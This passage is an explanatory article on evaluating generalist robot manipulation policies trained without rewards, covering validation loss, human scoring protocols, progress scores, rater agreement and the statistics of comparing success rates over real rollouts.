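# Evaluating generalist robot policies when no reward function is defined

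## What has to be supplied when a policy was trained without a reward?

A robot policy is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and often an instruction in words, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and outputs the next movement of the arm and gripper. Many policies do a single job, such as fitting a nut onto a rod, but a generalist policy is meant for many. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for policies that can carry out a wide range of tasks in many environments, and even on different robots. A prominent kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which developers make by taking a network that has already learned from images and text and training it further to output robot actions. Two examples are OpenVLA, whose weights are public, and π0.5,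 from the company Physical Intelligence.

Measuring how good such a policy is normally requires running it. One attempt at one task from one set of initial conditions is called a rollout, though some papers say trial or episode. The initial conditions are the starting placement of the objects, robot, cameras and lights. Performance can also depend on the embodiment, which is the robot's body together with its cameras and controls. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same object-picking policy on three mounted arms. It succeeded in 83% of attempts on an XArm 6, 79% on a Franka FR3 and 70% on a UR3e. The paper attributes the UR3e's lower figure to its short forward reach.

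A rollout is only video and a log of joint angles, so grading it requires a statement of which outcomes are good. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, engineers write that statement before training as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to states and actions. The learner is meant to maximise the expected sum of those numbers. Developers train most generalist policies without a reward function, and the obvious substitute is the loss used in training.

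### Closeness to the demonstrations

Generalist policies mostly learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times over while a computer records what the cameras saw and what the arm did. Behaviour cloning, the usual form of imitation learning, treats these recordings as an ordinary prediction problem: given this image, what did the person do next? With $N$ recorded moments, each an observation $o_i$ paired with the demonstrator's action $a_i$, training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the following loss small:

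$$L(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi(o_i),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is some measure of the gap between two actions. The formula doesn't include the outcome of the task, such as whether a mug reaches a shelf. A policy that closes the gripper a centimetre short of the handle can therefore have a nearly perfect loss and still leave the mug where it was. Validation loss is the same calculation on demonstrations kept out of training. It guards against a network that has merely memorised its examples, but it still only compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's.

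In most of machine learning, engineers can pick the model with the lowest validation loss. That is not enough for a robot policy, because its actions determine what it sees next. Suppose the gripper drifts one millimetre off the demonstrator's path, and each further step enlarges the offset by a tenth. After fifty steps the gripper is almost twelve centimetres away, and the policy is acting on a scene that no demonstration contained. Validation loss does not measure this drift, because it is computed only on frames from paths that a person steered.

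Researchers have known about compounding error for as long as imitation learning has existed. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to work by Pomerleau in 1988 and adds that the problem appears milder when actions come from a discrete set. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task for a broad class of learning methods, even when the training loss is easy to minimise, and that longer demonstrations do not help. These are worst-case theorems, so they show that such problems exist but not that a particular task, such as shelving a mug, is one of them. However, tests on a real UR5 arm in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) showed a similar pattern. A variant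 of OpenVLA with a better action format predicted single steps more accurately but still drifted or stalled when it ran on its own outputs.

The loss also leaves out timing, because it compares actions frame by frame without measuring how long the policy takes to produce them. Engineers often store a network's weights at lower precision to save memory. According to the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a 4-bit version of OpenVLA kept its real-robot success rate (71.9%, against 71.3% at the usual precision), while an 8-bit version fell to 58.1%. OpenVLA's developers attributed the drop to the 8-bit version's slower computation, which changed how the arm and the scene interacted.

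When a task has many correct solutions, comparing a policy's actions with demonstrations can also give a policy that does the task a worse score than one that fails. Suppose a bowl stands between the gripper and the mug, and the demonstrators went around it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. These two actions are recorded as −1 and +1, and $\ell$ is the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. A policy that picks a side at random matches the recorded action half the time and misses by 2 otherwise, so its average loss is 2. A policy that always outputs 0 moves the gripper straight into the bowl, but its average loss is 1.

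### How large the mismatch is

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured the gap on a low-cost SO-101 arm that had to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations: two VLAs, SmolVLA and π0.5, and two smaller networks trained from scratch, ACT and Diffusion Policy. He scored 82 trained networks on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with results from 930 real rollouts. Because the four policies use different losses, he also computed a common measure, the average difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.

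Among policies of the same kind, lower error went with more success, but the error carried no more information than the number of demonstrations. For ACT, the rank correlation between error and success (a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely two orderings agree) was −0.88, and the demonstration count alone would have produced −0.89. When different kinds of policy were compared at 200 demonstrations, the correlation was +0.90, so lower error went with less success. The policy with the lowest error in the study, a Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

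In 96% of that policy's rollouts, the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Testing on them may even reward staying still, since many recordings open with a moment of idling, when holding still is correct. When Cowling cut the idle openings out of the training data, success for matched Diffusion Policy networks rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, and the validation numbers had not predicted the change.

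The evaluation covered one task on one arm in one laboratory, under dimmer light than in the demonstrations. Cowling also notes that the ranking across policies is flawed, because he scored ACT over 100 future steps and Diffusion Policy over 24, and errors grow with distance into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 share a 50-step window, so they are the fair comparison. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Nearly all of the difference in success came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never started.

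Other studies mostly agree. Li and colleagues compared validation error with real success for six policy checkpoints (saved states of a network) on a Google robot, and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.308 between low error and high success, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, ran checkpoints in simulation throughout training. According to Cowling's summary, the one with the lowest validation loss could do 50 to 100% worse than the best. By contrast, *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023) reports that real-robot reward rose as validation error fell, based on four checkpoints of behaviour cloning at different stages of training. This fits Cowling's finding that error tracks how much a given kind of network has learned, but it doesn't justify using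 error to compare different policies.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a partial fix in *Critical Interval MSE*. They argue that long, harmless stretches of motion dominate the average error, since an arm can carry a bottle high or low without consequence but has to grip it precisely. They counted error only in the decisive stretches and allowed for small differences in timing, which strengthened the rank correlation with simulated success from −0.61 to −0.87 over 27 checkpoints. A vision-language model identified the decisive stretches using written criteria, such as purposeful contact with an object or precision near a target. The improved metric therefore relies on added information about what the task is for. Huang and colleagues do not offer it as a replacement for rollouts.

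### What a training reward would have provided

Reinforcement learning does not face this problem in the same form. Write $r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward at step $t$. Training tries to maximise the expected return, the average total over a rollout of $T$ steps:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The same $J$ can then grade any policy, including one trained another way. If $r$ is 1 at the last step when the mug stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise, $J$ is the probability of success. Mandlekar and colleagues did this with a simulator that gave a reward for completing the task. They could therefore compare imitation and reinforcement learning on the same scale, and could see that choosing checkpoints by validation loss gave the wrong ones.

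With a reward, evaluators can sometimes estimate a policy's return without new rollouts by using off-policy evaluation, which relies on recordings of a different policy. Gao and colleagues cite a method whose ranking of 15 grasping policies had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their real success, though they also cite a benchmark on which no such method was reliable across tasks. These methods need rewards or success labels, and a bare recording of somebody moving a mug has neither. Even with a reward, $J$ may be a poor measure of performance, because the engineer may have made mistakes in writing the reward.

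"No reward" means that nobody wrote a reward function for training, but people still applied a standard of success. The demonstrators knew what they were trying to do, and Cui and colleagues discarded failed attempts before training on the remaining 20,365 demonstrations. Discarding failures required judging which demonstrations succeeded, but that judgement does not score new rollouts by the finished policy.

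### An evaluation as three choices

The evaluator has to supply what training left out, and this comes down to three choices. One is a distribution $D$ over tasks and initial conditions, which fixes what the policy has to attempt and how often. Another is a criterion $c$ that gives each rollout a mark, either pass or fail or something more graded. The last is a rule $G$ that combines the marks into a score. For $n$ rollouts $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ of policy $\pi$, with instructions $g_i$ and initial conditions $s_i$:

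$$\text{Score}(\pi)=G\big(c(\tau_1,g_1),\dots,c(\tau_n,g_n)\big),\qquad (g_i,s_i)\sim D,\quad \tau_i\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid g_i,s_i)$$

If each rollout is marked 0 or 1 and $G$ is a plain average, the score is the success rate, the share of rollouts that meet the criterion.

In an invented example, two policies, P and Q, are told to "put the mug on the shelf". Each makes ten attempts with the mug alone on the table and ten with the mug behind a bowl. P gets the mug onto the shelf 9 times when it is alone and 3 times when it is behind the bowl, while Q does so 7 and 6 times, respectively. All the mugs P puts on the shelf end upright, but Q leaves some on their sides, so only 4 of its attempts from each starting position end with an upright mug.

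| Mix of starts ($D$) | Criterion ($c$) | Rule ($G$) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half alone, half behind the bowl | On the shelf | Average | 60% | 65% |
| Four-fifths alone, one-fifth behind the bowl | On the shelf | Average | 78% | 68% |
| Half and half | On the shelf and upright | Average | 60% | 40% |
| Half and half | On the shelf | Worse of the two starts | 30% | 60% |

Each policy's behaviour is the same in every row, but Q leads in the first and last rows and P leads in the middle two. A household where mugs mostly stand in the open should prefer P. One with a crowded table might prefer Q, unless it minds mugs being left on their sides. The instruction doesn't specify which of these preferences to score by, whether the gripper has to let go, how long the robot may take, whether a second try counts, or how to score a run that delivers the mug safely but damages a plate.

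The same scheme covers comparisons between two policies if $c$ takes a pair of rollouts and returns the better one, and $G$ turns many of these choices into a ranking.

The formula also does not specify where the rollouts happen or who or what applies the criterion. A person can stand by the robot and mark each attempt; *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) sets out rules for doing this. Li and colleagues run the policy in a physics simulator, where a short program can read the position of every object. A learned model can judge from camera images whether the mug reached the shelf, or generate the images that the policy's actions would have led to. A person can also watch two policies attempt the same task, without knowing which is which, and say which did better. RoboArena, a project described by Gao and colleagues, gathered such judgments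 at seven institutions.

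## How does a person decide whether a rollout succeeded?

When a person scores each rollout, the result depends on the protocol, the rules for setting up, running and scoring it. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a protocol for each of 20 tasks, five for each of four robots: the low-cost SO-101 arm, a Franka arm, a pair of YAM arms, and the G1, a walking humanoid. In their Fine-tune Track, they trained five VLAs on the same 100 demonstrations of a task and then gave each policy 25 attempts at it.

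Each task has a card that lists the instruction, the objects and their starting positions, a time limit, the success criterion and intermediate steps that earn partial credit. For the instruction "Close laptop", the laptop starts open on the table with its screen facing the robot, the policy has 20 seconds, and the attempt succeeds if the lid ends up completely closed. A second laboratory could follow the card and still get different results, because the people running the evaluation have to make some decisions themselves at every stage.

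### From instruction to reset

Two of the RoboColosseum cards have the same instruction, "Clean the table", but different success criteria. One requires two tissues to end up on a dustpan, and the other requires a spoon, a fork, a cup and its cap to end up in a tray. The instruction on a third card is to open a microwave and take out the bowl, but the criterion also requires the door to be half closed at the end. A laboratory that wrote its own criterion from that instruction would probably pass a rollout that left the door wide open.

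Evaluators can disagree even when they watch the same attempt. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated for a few seconds with the cup above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the researchers thought it had failed and a third thought it had succeeded. They recommend writing a detailed criterion before testing, in this case that the robot pours out all the ice and returns the cup to the table without tipping it. The person who designed the behaviour should write the criterion and somebody else should apply it, since a newcomer is more likely to notice what it leaves out. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), by contrast, the three scorers wrote the scoring rules themselves, and one person scored every trial of a given task. This keeps the scores consistent within the study, but it doesn't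 test whether an outsider would read the rules the same way.

Before each rollout, someone has to lay out the scene. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting arrangements, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of rollouts. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had been given mainly easy starts and the other mainly hard ones, the researchers could have concluded that the first was far better. After reorganising the laboratory, they ran one policy again from four of the arrangements. It failed in all 8 rollouts, although it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 from the same arrangements. Because the starts matched, the researchers could suspect that something else in the room had changed.

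To match scenes, they suggest marking positions on the table or overlaying a reference photograph on the live camera image. They also want papers to report the starting arrangements and whether these resemble those in the training data. *OpenHLM* (2026), which tests humanoids, uses photographs to repeat the same five starting scenes per task for every policy. Nguyen and colleagues allow more variation, letting object positions and conditions differ between rollouts within the limits of the card.

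The time limit can also change a result. RoboColosseum's limits range from 20 seconds for the laptop task to 150 seconds for the humanoid's tasks, while *AR-VLA* (2026) allows 40 seconds and *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) allows three minutes. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a robot push a bowl across a table, one policy took 4 seconds in one rollout and 15 in another, in which the robot first moved back and forth above the bowl without touching it. Both counted as successes, but the slower one would have failed under a 10-second limit.

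An operator may have to stop the policy during a rollout. Protocols differ on when to stop it and on how stopping affects the score.

| Protocol | When the operator ends a rollout early | Score after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| RoboColosseum | Risk of damage to the robot or objects | Zero |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | A collision or other safety event, or three failed subtasks in a row | Credit for the steps already completed |
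| *AR-VLA* | Risk of damage to the robot only; other collisions are allowed | Highest stage reached |

Suppose a policy puts a cup into a drawer, completing three of four equally weighted steps, and then pushes so hard against the drawer that the operator has to stop it. It scores 0% under the RoboColosseum rule and 75% under the other two. Nguyen and colleagues also stopped two whole tests for safety and counted the remaining attempts as zeros. The policy LingBot-VLA v2 therefore scores 0% on the YAM drawer task after one rollout, and GR00T N1.7 scores 0% on the microwave task after nine. These scores mean that the policies were too unsafe to keep testing, not that they were seen to fail 25 times.

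Evaluators also need a rule for retries. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) allows three attempts per object in some tasks, such as stacking bowls, but lists no limit for others, such as folding a towel.

An evaluator who knows which policy is running may unintentionally favour it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend alternating the policies within one session and hiding their identities. They also recommend excluding the people who recorded the demonstrations from the evaluation, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) follows much of this advice. Its evaluators ran the policies blind, in random order, from matched starting arrangements.

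Once the robot stops, the evaluator applies the criterion. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Of these, 98 state a success criterion, and no two state the same one. One grasping paper required the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation. Abuelsamen argues that other people can repeat a test if it specifies a distance, a duration and a number of trials, but not if it relies on a rubric. Some of the RoboColosseum cards meet this standard. The Franka drawer task requires the drawer to be at least 70% open for at least a second. Others do not. The bowl-stacking card, for example, requires a "stable" stack but doesn't specify how long it must remain stable.

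Precise rules can be repeatable and still wrong. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the automatic checks in a kitchen simulator, RoboCasa365, with people's judgments of the same rollouts and found that the two agreed only 69.09% of the time. In one rollout, the task was to place a mug under a coffee dispenser. The simulator passed it because the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper had moved away, but a sensible person using a vaguer criterion would have failed it because the mug was lying on its side.

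Finally, someone has to reset the scene. According to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), a person still prepares the starting scene before every rollout in the established real-robot benchmarks, even those that standardise the hardware. A careless reset changes the next rollout's starting arrangement. Resetting is also slow, which is why *OpenHLM* ran only five rollouts per policy and task.

### Pass marks and partial credit

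A success rate does not show how the failures happened. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies on the task of putting an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts and the second in 14. In six of its seven failures, the first policy dropped the bar or failed to grasp it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. A person working with these robots might well prefer one kind of failure, and an engineer would fix the two kinds differently. The researchers recommend that papers describe common and surprising failures, report how often they occur, and include images or videos.

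They also recommend a rubric of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator fills in while watching. In a pancake task, one policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 rollouts, but the rubric showed that it had picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. It usually failed at lifting the pancake afterwards. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Beyond Binary Success*, where a policy that always completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero.

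A progress score turns such a rubric into a number. In the Fine-tune Track, each task has $K$ progress criteria, mostly four or five, and the evaluator records the number $s_n$ that rollout $n$ satisfied. Over $N$ rollouts, the progress score (PS) and success rate (SR) are:

$$\text{PS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{s_n}{K},\qquad \text{SR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{rollout } n \text{ succeeds}]$$

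The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each criterion has the same weight, and $N$ is 25.

The laptop has four criteria. The robot earns a quarter of the marks for touching the lid and starting to lower it, half for closing it halfway, three quarters for nearly closing it with a visible gap, and full marks for closing it. The policy MolmoAct2 got the lid at least nearly closed in 24 of 25 rollouts but closed it in only 7. Seven rollouts thus score 4, seventeen score 3, and the reported average implies that the last one scored 1:

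$$\text{PS}=\frac{7\times4+17\times3+1\times1}{25\times4}=80\%,\qquad \text{SR}=\frac{7}{25}=28\%$$

This calculation treats the criteria as ordered levels. If $s_n$ counted the true statements, a fully closed lid would lose a mark for having no visible gap.

The next table gives both measures for the laptop and the averages over the five tasks on the YAM arms and on the humanoid.

| Policy | Laptop PS | Laptop SR | YAM PS | YAM SR | G1 PS | G1 SR |
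|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92% | 68% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 16.3% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 80% | 28% | 72.1% | 49.6% | 19.8% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 51% | 20% | 48.3% | 30.4% | 23.2% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 26% | 0% | 89.1% | 75.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 13% | 4% | 52.6% | 20.0% | 22.7% | 0% |

Success rate and progress sometimes rank policies differently. On the laptop task, G0.5 made twice as much progress as GR00T N1.7 but never closed the lid, while GR00T N1.7 closed it once. On the YAM arms, GR00T N1.7 made more progress than LingBot-VLA v2 but had a lower success rate. Success rate is more useful to someone who wants the laptop closed, because progress also gives credit for a partly closed lid. Progress is more useful to a developer, because it distinguishes MolmoAct2, which needs to learn a final push, from G0.5, which rarely got the lid halfway down. Snyder and colleagues also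 find that progress scores can separate two policies in fewer rollouts.

A policy's apparent progress depends on how the card's writer divided the task into steps. A robot earns half the marks for touching a screwdriver but failing to grasp it on the card for taking the screwdriver out of a box, but only a quarter for grasping and lifting a bowl on the card for stacking bowls. Scores also depend on the choice to weight the steps equally. If closing the laptop were worth 70% of the marks and each earlier step 10%, MolmoAct2 would score 49% instead of 80%, and π0.5 would score 78% instead of 92%.

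Other laboratories weight their steps unequally. For placing a cup, the *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* gives half the marks for the grasp, while the RoboColosseum card for putting a mug on a coaster gives a quarter for grasping the mug. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026) adds a bonus only if the rollout deals with all four objects, which widens the score gap between nearly finishing and finishing.

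The humanoid's results show both the value and the limits of progress scores. No policy completed any of its five tasks, so success rates can't be used to rank the policies, while average progress ranges from 13.3% to 23.2%. However, each task has five to seven criteria, and for every policy, fewer than 40% of rollouts satisfied more than one. For four of the five tasks, the first criterion is "Walk forward". A policy that walked towards the dish rack in every rollout and then did nothing would score 20% on the plate task.

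Some of these criteria describe one particular way of doing the task. The card for hanging keys on a hook gives credit for squatting, switching hands and walking forward, even though it describes a starting arrangement in which the robot doesn't need to walk. A robot that reached over and hung up the keys would meet the success criterion but not all the progress criteria. The progress score therefore partly measures whether the policy followed the expected sequence of movements, and the ranking on the humanoid should carry little weight.

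### Speed, smoothness and unsafe contact

Neither measure captures much of how the robot behaved along the way. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize household benchmarks for scoring only the final positions of objects, which can exaggerate performance by ignoring unsafe events. In the energy-bar test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues chose not to count collisions with other items as failures. They said so in their report, so readers who care about collisions know to look for that information elsewhere.

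Common additions are completion time, path length, smoothness, collisions and dropped objects, as *Shades of Success* (2026) notes in its overview of earlier work. Engineers often measure smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) computes it from the commanded joint positions $q$ at successive time steps $\Delta t$ apart:

$$j_t=\frac{q_{t+3}-3q_{t+2}+3q_{t+1}-q_t}{\Delta t^3}$$

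Jerk is zero when a joint moves at constant speed or accelerates steadily, and high when it twitches. The same paper counts a rollout as unsafe if the arm or hand hits the table with more than 20 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram object. That threshold is again a choice, and a laboratory with a more fragile table could reasonably set it lower.

These measures can distinguish between policies that succeed about equally often. In a box-packing task in *RoboEval* (2025), π0.5 and ACT succeeded 54% and 48% of the time, with overlapping margins of error, but ACT moved with about a quarter as much jerk. Across eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate came first on only 33% of the other measures.

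Taken alone, though, most of them reward doing nothing. A robot that never leaves its rest position has no jerk and hits nothing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran into a version of this when they wrote a formal rule for bowl pushing, which said that at all times, if the robot is in contact with something, the gripper must be above a certain height:

$$\Box\big((\textit{contact}>100)\rightarrow(z>0.25)\big)$$

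The box means "always", $\textit{contact}$ is a sensor reading, and $z$ is the gripper's height. Software can check this rule on every rollout and compute how far the robot was from breaking it. The rollouts that scored safest were those where the robot missed the bowl, because a robot that touches nothing cannot break the rule. The researchers read the result together with the rubric, which showed that one policy had missed the bowl nine times.

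Evaluators can avoid the problem by measuring quality only in successful rollouts, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues did for the energy bar. But then a policy that succeeds only from easy starts can look faster and smoother than one that also succeeds from hard ones. Comparing successes from the same starting arrangements would be fairer, though it would leave fewer rollouts to compare.

### How often two people give the same mark

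The disagreement over the ice is only an anecdote, but a few studies have measured how often evaluators disagree. In *RoboLineage* (2026), experts independently labelled 500 rollouts from 25 tasks. They agreed on the outcome in 97.0% of rollouts and on the phase of failure in 91.0%. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of a robot that handles an endoscope, an external evaluator agreed with the record made during the trial in all 546 cases, once the researchers had reduced the outcomes to two categories. Agreement seems to have been lower in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), where two people judged surgical tasks in model-generated videos. Their intraclass correlation, a measure on which 1 means identical ratings, was at most 0.836.

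Raw agreement can flatter the judges when nearly every rollout has the same outcome. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two judges agree on 97% of rollouts. If each passes half of them, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.94. If each passes only 5%, chance would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.68. The second case is closer to testing today's policies on hard tasks, where a few disputed successes can make up much of the success count.

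Overall, these figures suggest that people can judge clear tasks reliably. At 97% agreement, two judges would differ on fewer than one rollout in 25. But judges in such studies label the same rollouts for the same tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that two laboratories would write the same success criterion. For example, judges who all accept a mug on its side would agree perfectly, even if another laboratory would count it as a failure. Abuelsamen's survey suggests that laboratories would write different criteria.

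Grading quality is harder than marking success, though trained raters still agree fairly well. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted 908 successful rollouts into high, medium and low quality, with a kappa of 0.85. They used a written guide, which for one task allowed a medium-quality rollout at most one collision and one dropped object. Ten experts graded rollouts from 1 to 10 for *Eval-Actions* (2026), where the intraclass correlation for a single expert's grade was 0.88. Averaging several people's ratings improves reliability, which reached 0.951 for the mean of eight ratings in *BOT-Scale* (2026). Annotators disagreed more when choosing the better of two videos in *R2S-Eval* (2026), where all three made the same choice on about 80% of pairs.

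Many evaluations have only one person judge each rollout. *The Imitator Game* (2026) divides its judging among ten volunteers, with one person for each item, and lists a measure of agreement between judges as a planned addition. For its real-robot rollouts, that person's mark is the only record of success or failure.

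## How many real rollouts does it take to tell two policies apart?

Even when every rollout is scored correctly, a measured success rate depends partly on luck. If a policy puts a mug on a shelf in 60% of attempts over the long run, about 38% of ten-rollout tests will show at least 7 successes, and about 37% will show at most 5. Two laboratories could therefore report 70% and 50% for the same policy. A paper that reports those figures for two different policies has to show that luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

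### Rollouts as coin flips

The simplest model treats each rollout as the flip of a biased coin, which comes up "success" with an unknown probability $p$. If the flips are independent and $p$ stays fixed, the probability of $s$ successes in $n$ rollouts is

$$P(s\mid n,p)=\binom{n}{s}\,p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}$$

An evaluator knows $s$ and $n$ and wants to work back to $p$. One way is to compute a confidence interval. Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat p=s/n$ has the endpoints

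$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

With $z=1.96$, about 95% of Wilson intervals would contain the true success rate if evaluators repeated the experiment many times. The interval runs from 40% to 89% for 7 successes in 10, and from 24% to 76% for 5 in 10. When every rollout fails, the simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which would imply certainty. For a policy that fails all 25 attempts, as happened on the humanoid tasks in RoboColosseum, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 13%.

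The other way is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of $p$ was before testing, and updates it with the results. If every value was equally plausible, the updated distribution (the posterior) is

$$p\mid s,n\;\sim\;\text{Beta}(s+1,\;n-s+1)$$

An evaluator can use two such curves to calculate the probability that one policy is better than the other. If one policy succeeds in 7 of 10 rollouts and the other in 5 of 10, the curves are Beta(8, 4) and Beta(6, 6), and the policy with the lower score has a 19% chance of being the better one.

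Kress-Gazit and colleagues did the same calculation for two pancake-flipping policies, one of which succeeded in 15 of 18 rollouts (83%) and the other in 11 of 17 (65%). Despite this gap, they estimated a probability of 0.11 that the second policy was better, and an exact calculation from the two Beta curves gives 0.113. This probability depends heavily on the number of rollouts. At nearly the same success rates, it is 0.28 for 5 of 6 against 6 of 9, and below 0.001 for 150 of 180 against 110 of 170. The researchers therefore ask authors to report counts as well as percentages.

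Two policies can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean no difference. If one policy succeeds in 60 of 100 rollouts and another in 45 of 100, their Wilson intervals overlap between 50% and 55%, but a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two policies were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant when it is below 0.05. For 7 of 10 against 5 of 10, the p-value is 0.65.

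### What precision costs

An interval is widest when a policy succeeds half the time. At $\hat p=0.5$, the Wilson formula reduces to a half-width of

$$\frac{z}{2\sqrt{n+z^2}}$$

With 100 rollouts, the interval extends 9.6 percentage points either way, and 93 rollouts are just enough for ten points. Abuelsamen rounds the requirement to 100 for each policy, task and condition. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark, also advises at least 100 attempts per task for claims about a single task. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the interval from ten points either way to five takes about four times as many rollouts, 381 instead of 93.

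Comparing two policies costs more, since both rates are uncertain. The usual calculation fixes two error rates in advance. One is the chance $\alpha$ of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and the other is the chance $\beta$ of missing one that does. The power of the test is $1-\beta$. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number of independent rollouts needed per policy is approximately

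$$n=\frac{\Big(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For success rates of 60% and 70%, with $\alpha=5\%$ and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. The formula gives 356 rollouts per policy, the figure Gao and colleagues cite. That is 712 rollouts in total, or about 36 hours of robot time if each takes three minutes including the reset. Telling 60% from 65% would take 1,471 rollouts per policy.

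The next table applies both formulas to rates around 50%. The last column is only approximate for small numbers of rollouts.

| Rollouts per policy | 95% interval around an observed 50% | True gap that a test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±26 points | 59 points |
| 20 | ±20 points | 43 points |
| 50 | ±13 points | 28 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | 20 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | 14 points |
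| 400 | ±5 points | 10 points |

Evaluators can sometimes use fewer rollouts by running both policies from the same starting arrangements and comparing the results pair by pair. If both succeed from an easy start or both fail from a hard one, the pair doesn't favour either, so only pairs with different outcomes count. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs, or 114 rollouts, are enough to detect a 20-point gap if the two policies have different outcomes in 30% of pairs. Without pairing, telling a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 186 rollouts. But the reduction depends on the 30% figure, which Abuelsamen assumed because papers don't report it. If the outcomes in each pair were unrelated, policies with success rates of 50% and 70% would differ in half of the pairs. The test would then need 96 pairs, or 192 rollouts, slightly more than without pairing.

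### Where the coin-flip model breaks

All these calculations assume that $p$ stays fixed and that the rollouts are independent. Real rollouts often violate both assumptions, and some of the resulting errors don't shrink with more rollouts.

A policy's success rate can change during testing as cameras shift, grippers wear and daylight changes. The shirt-folding policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested after reorganising their laboratory failed all 8 rollouts. At its earlier success rate of 65%, this would happen in about one of every 4,400 sets of 8 rollouts, so the rate had almost certainly changed. If a team tests one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, and worse light lowers the second policy's success rate by ten percentage points, more rollouts will only make the team more confident in a difference caused by the light. Alternating the policies within a session spreads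 such changes over both.

A second problem is that rollouts from the same starting arrangement tend to turn out alike. The 25 shirt-folding rollouts per policy came from only five arrangements, so they contain much less information about how the policy would do from a new arrangement than 25 independent coin flips would. A common approximation for $n$ rollouts in groups of $m$, where outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, is

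$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

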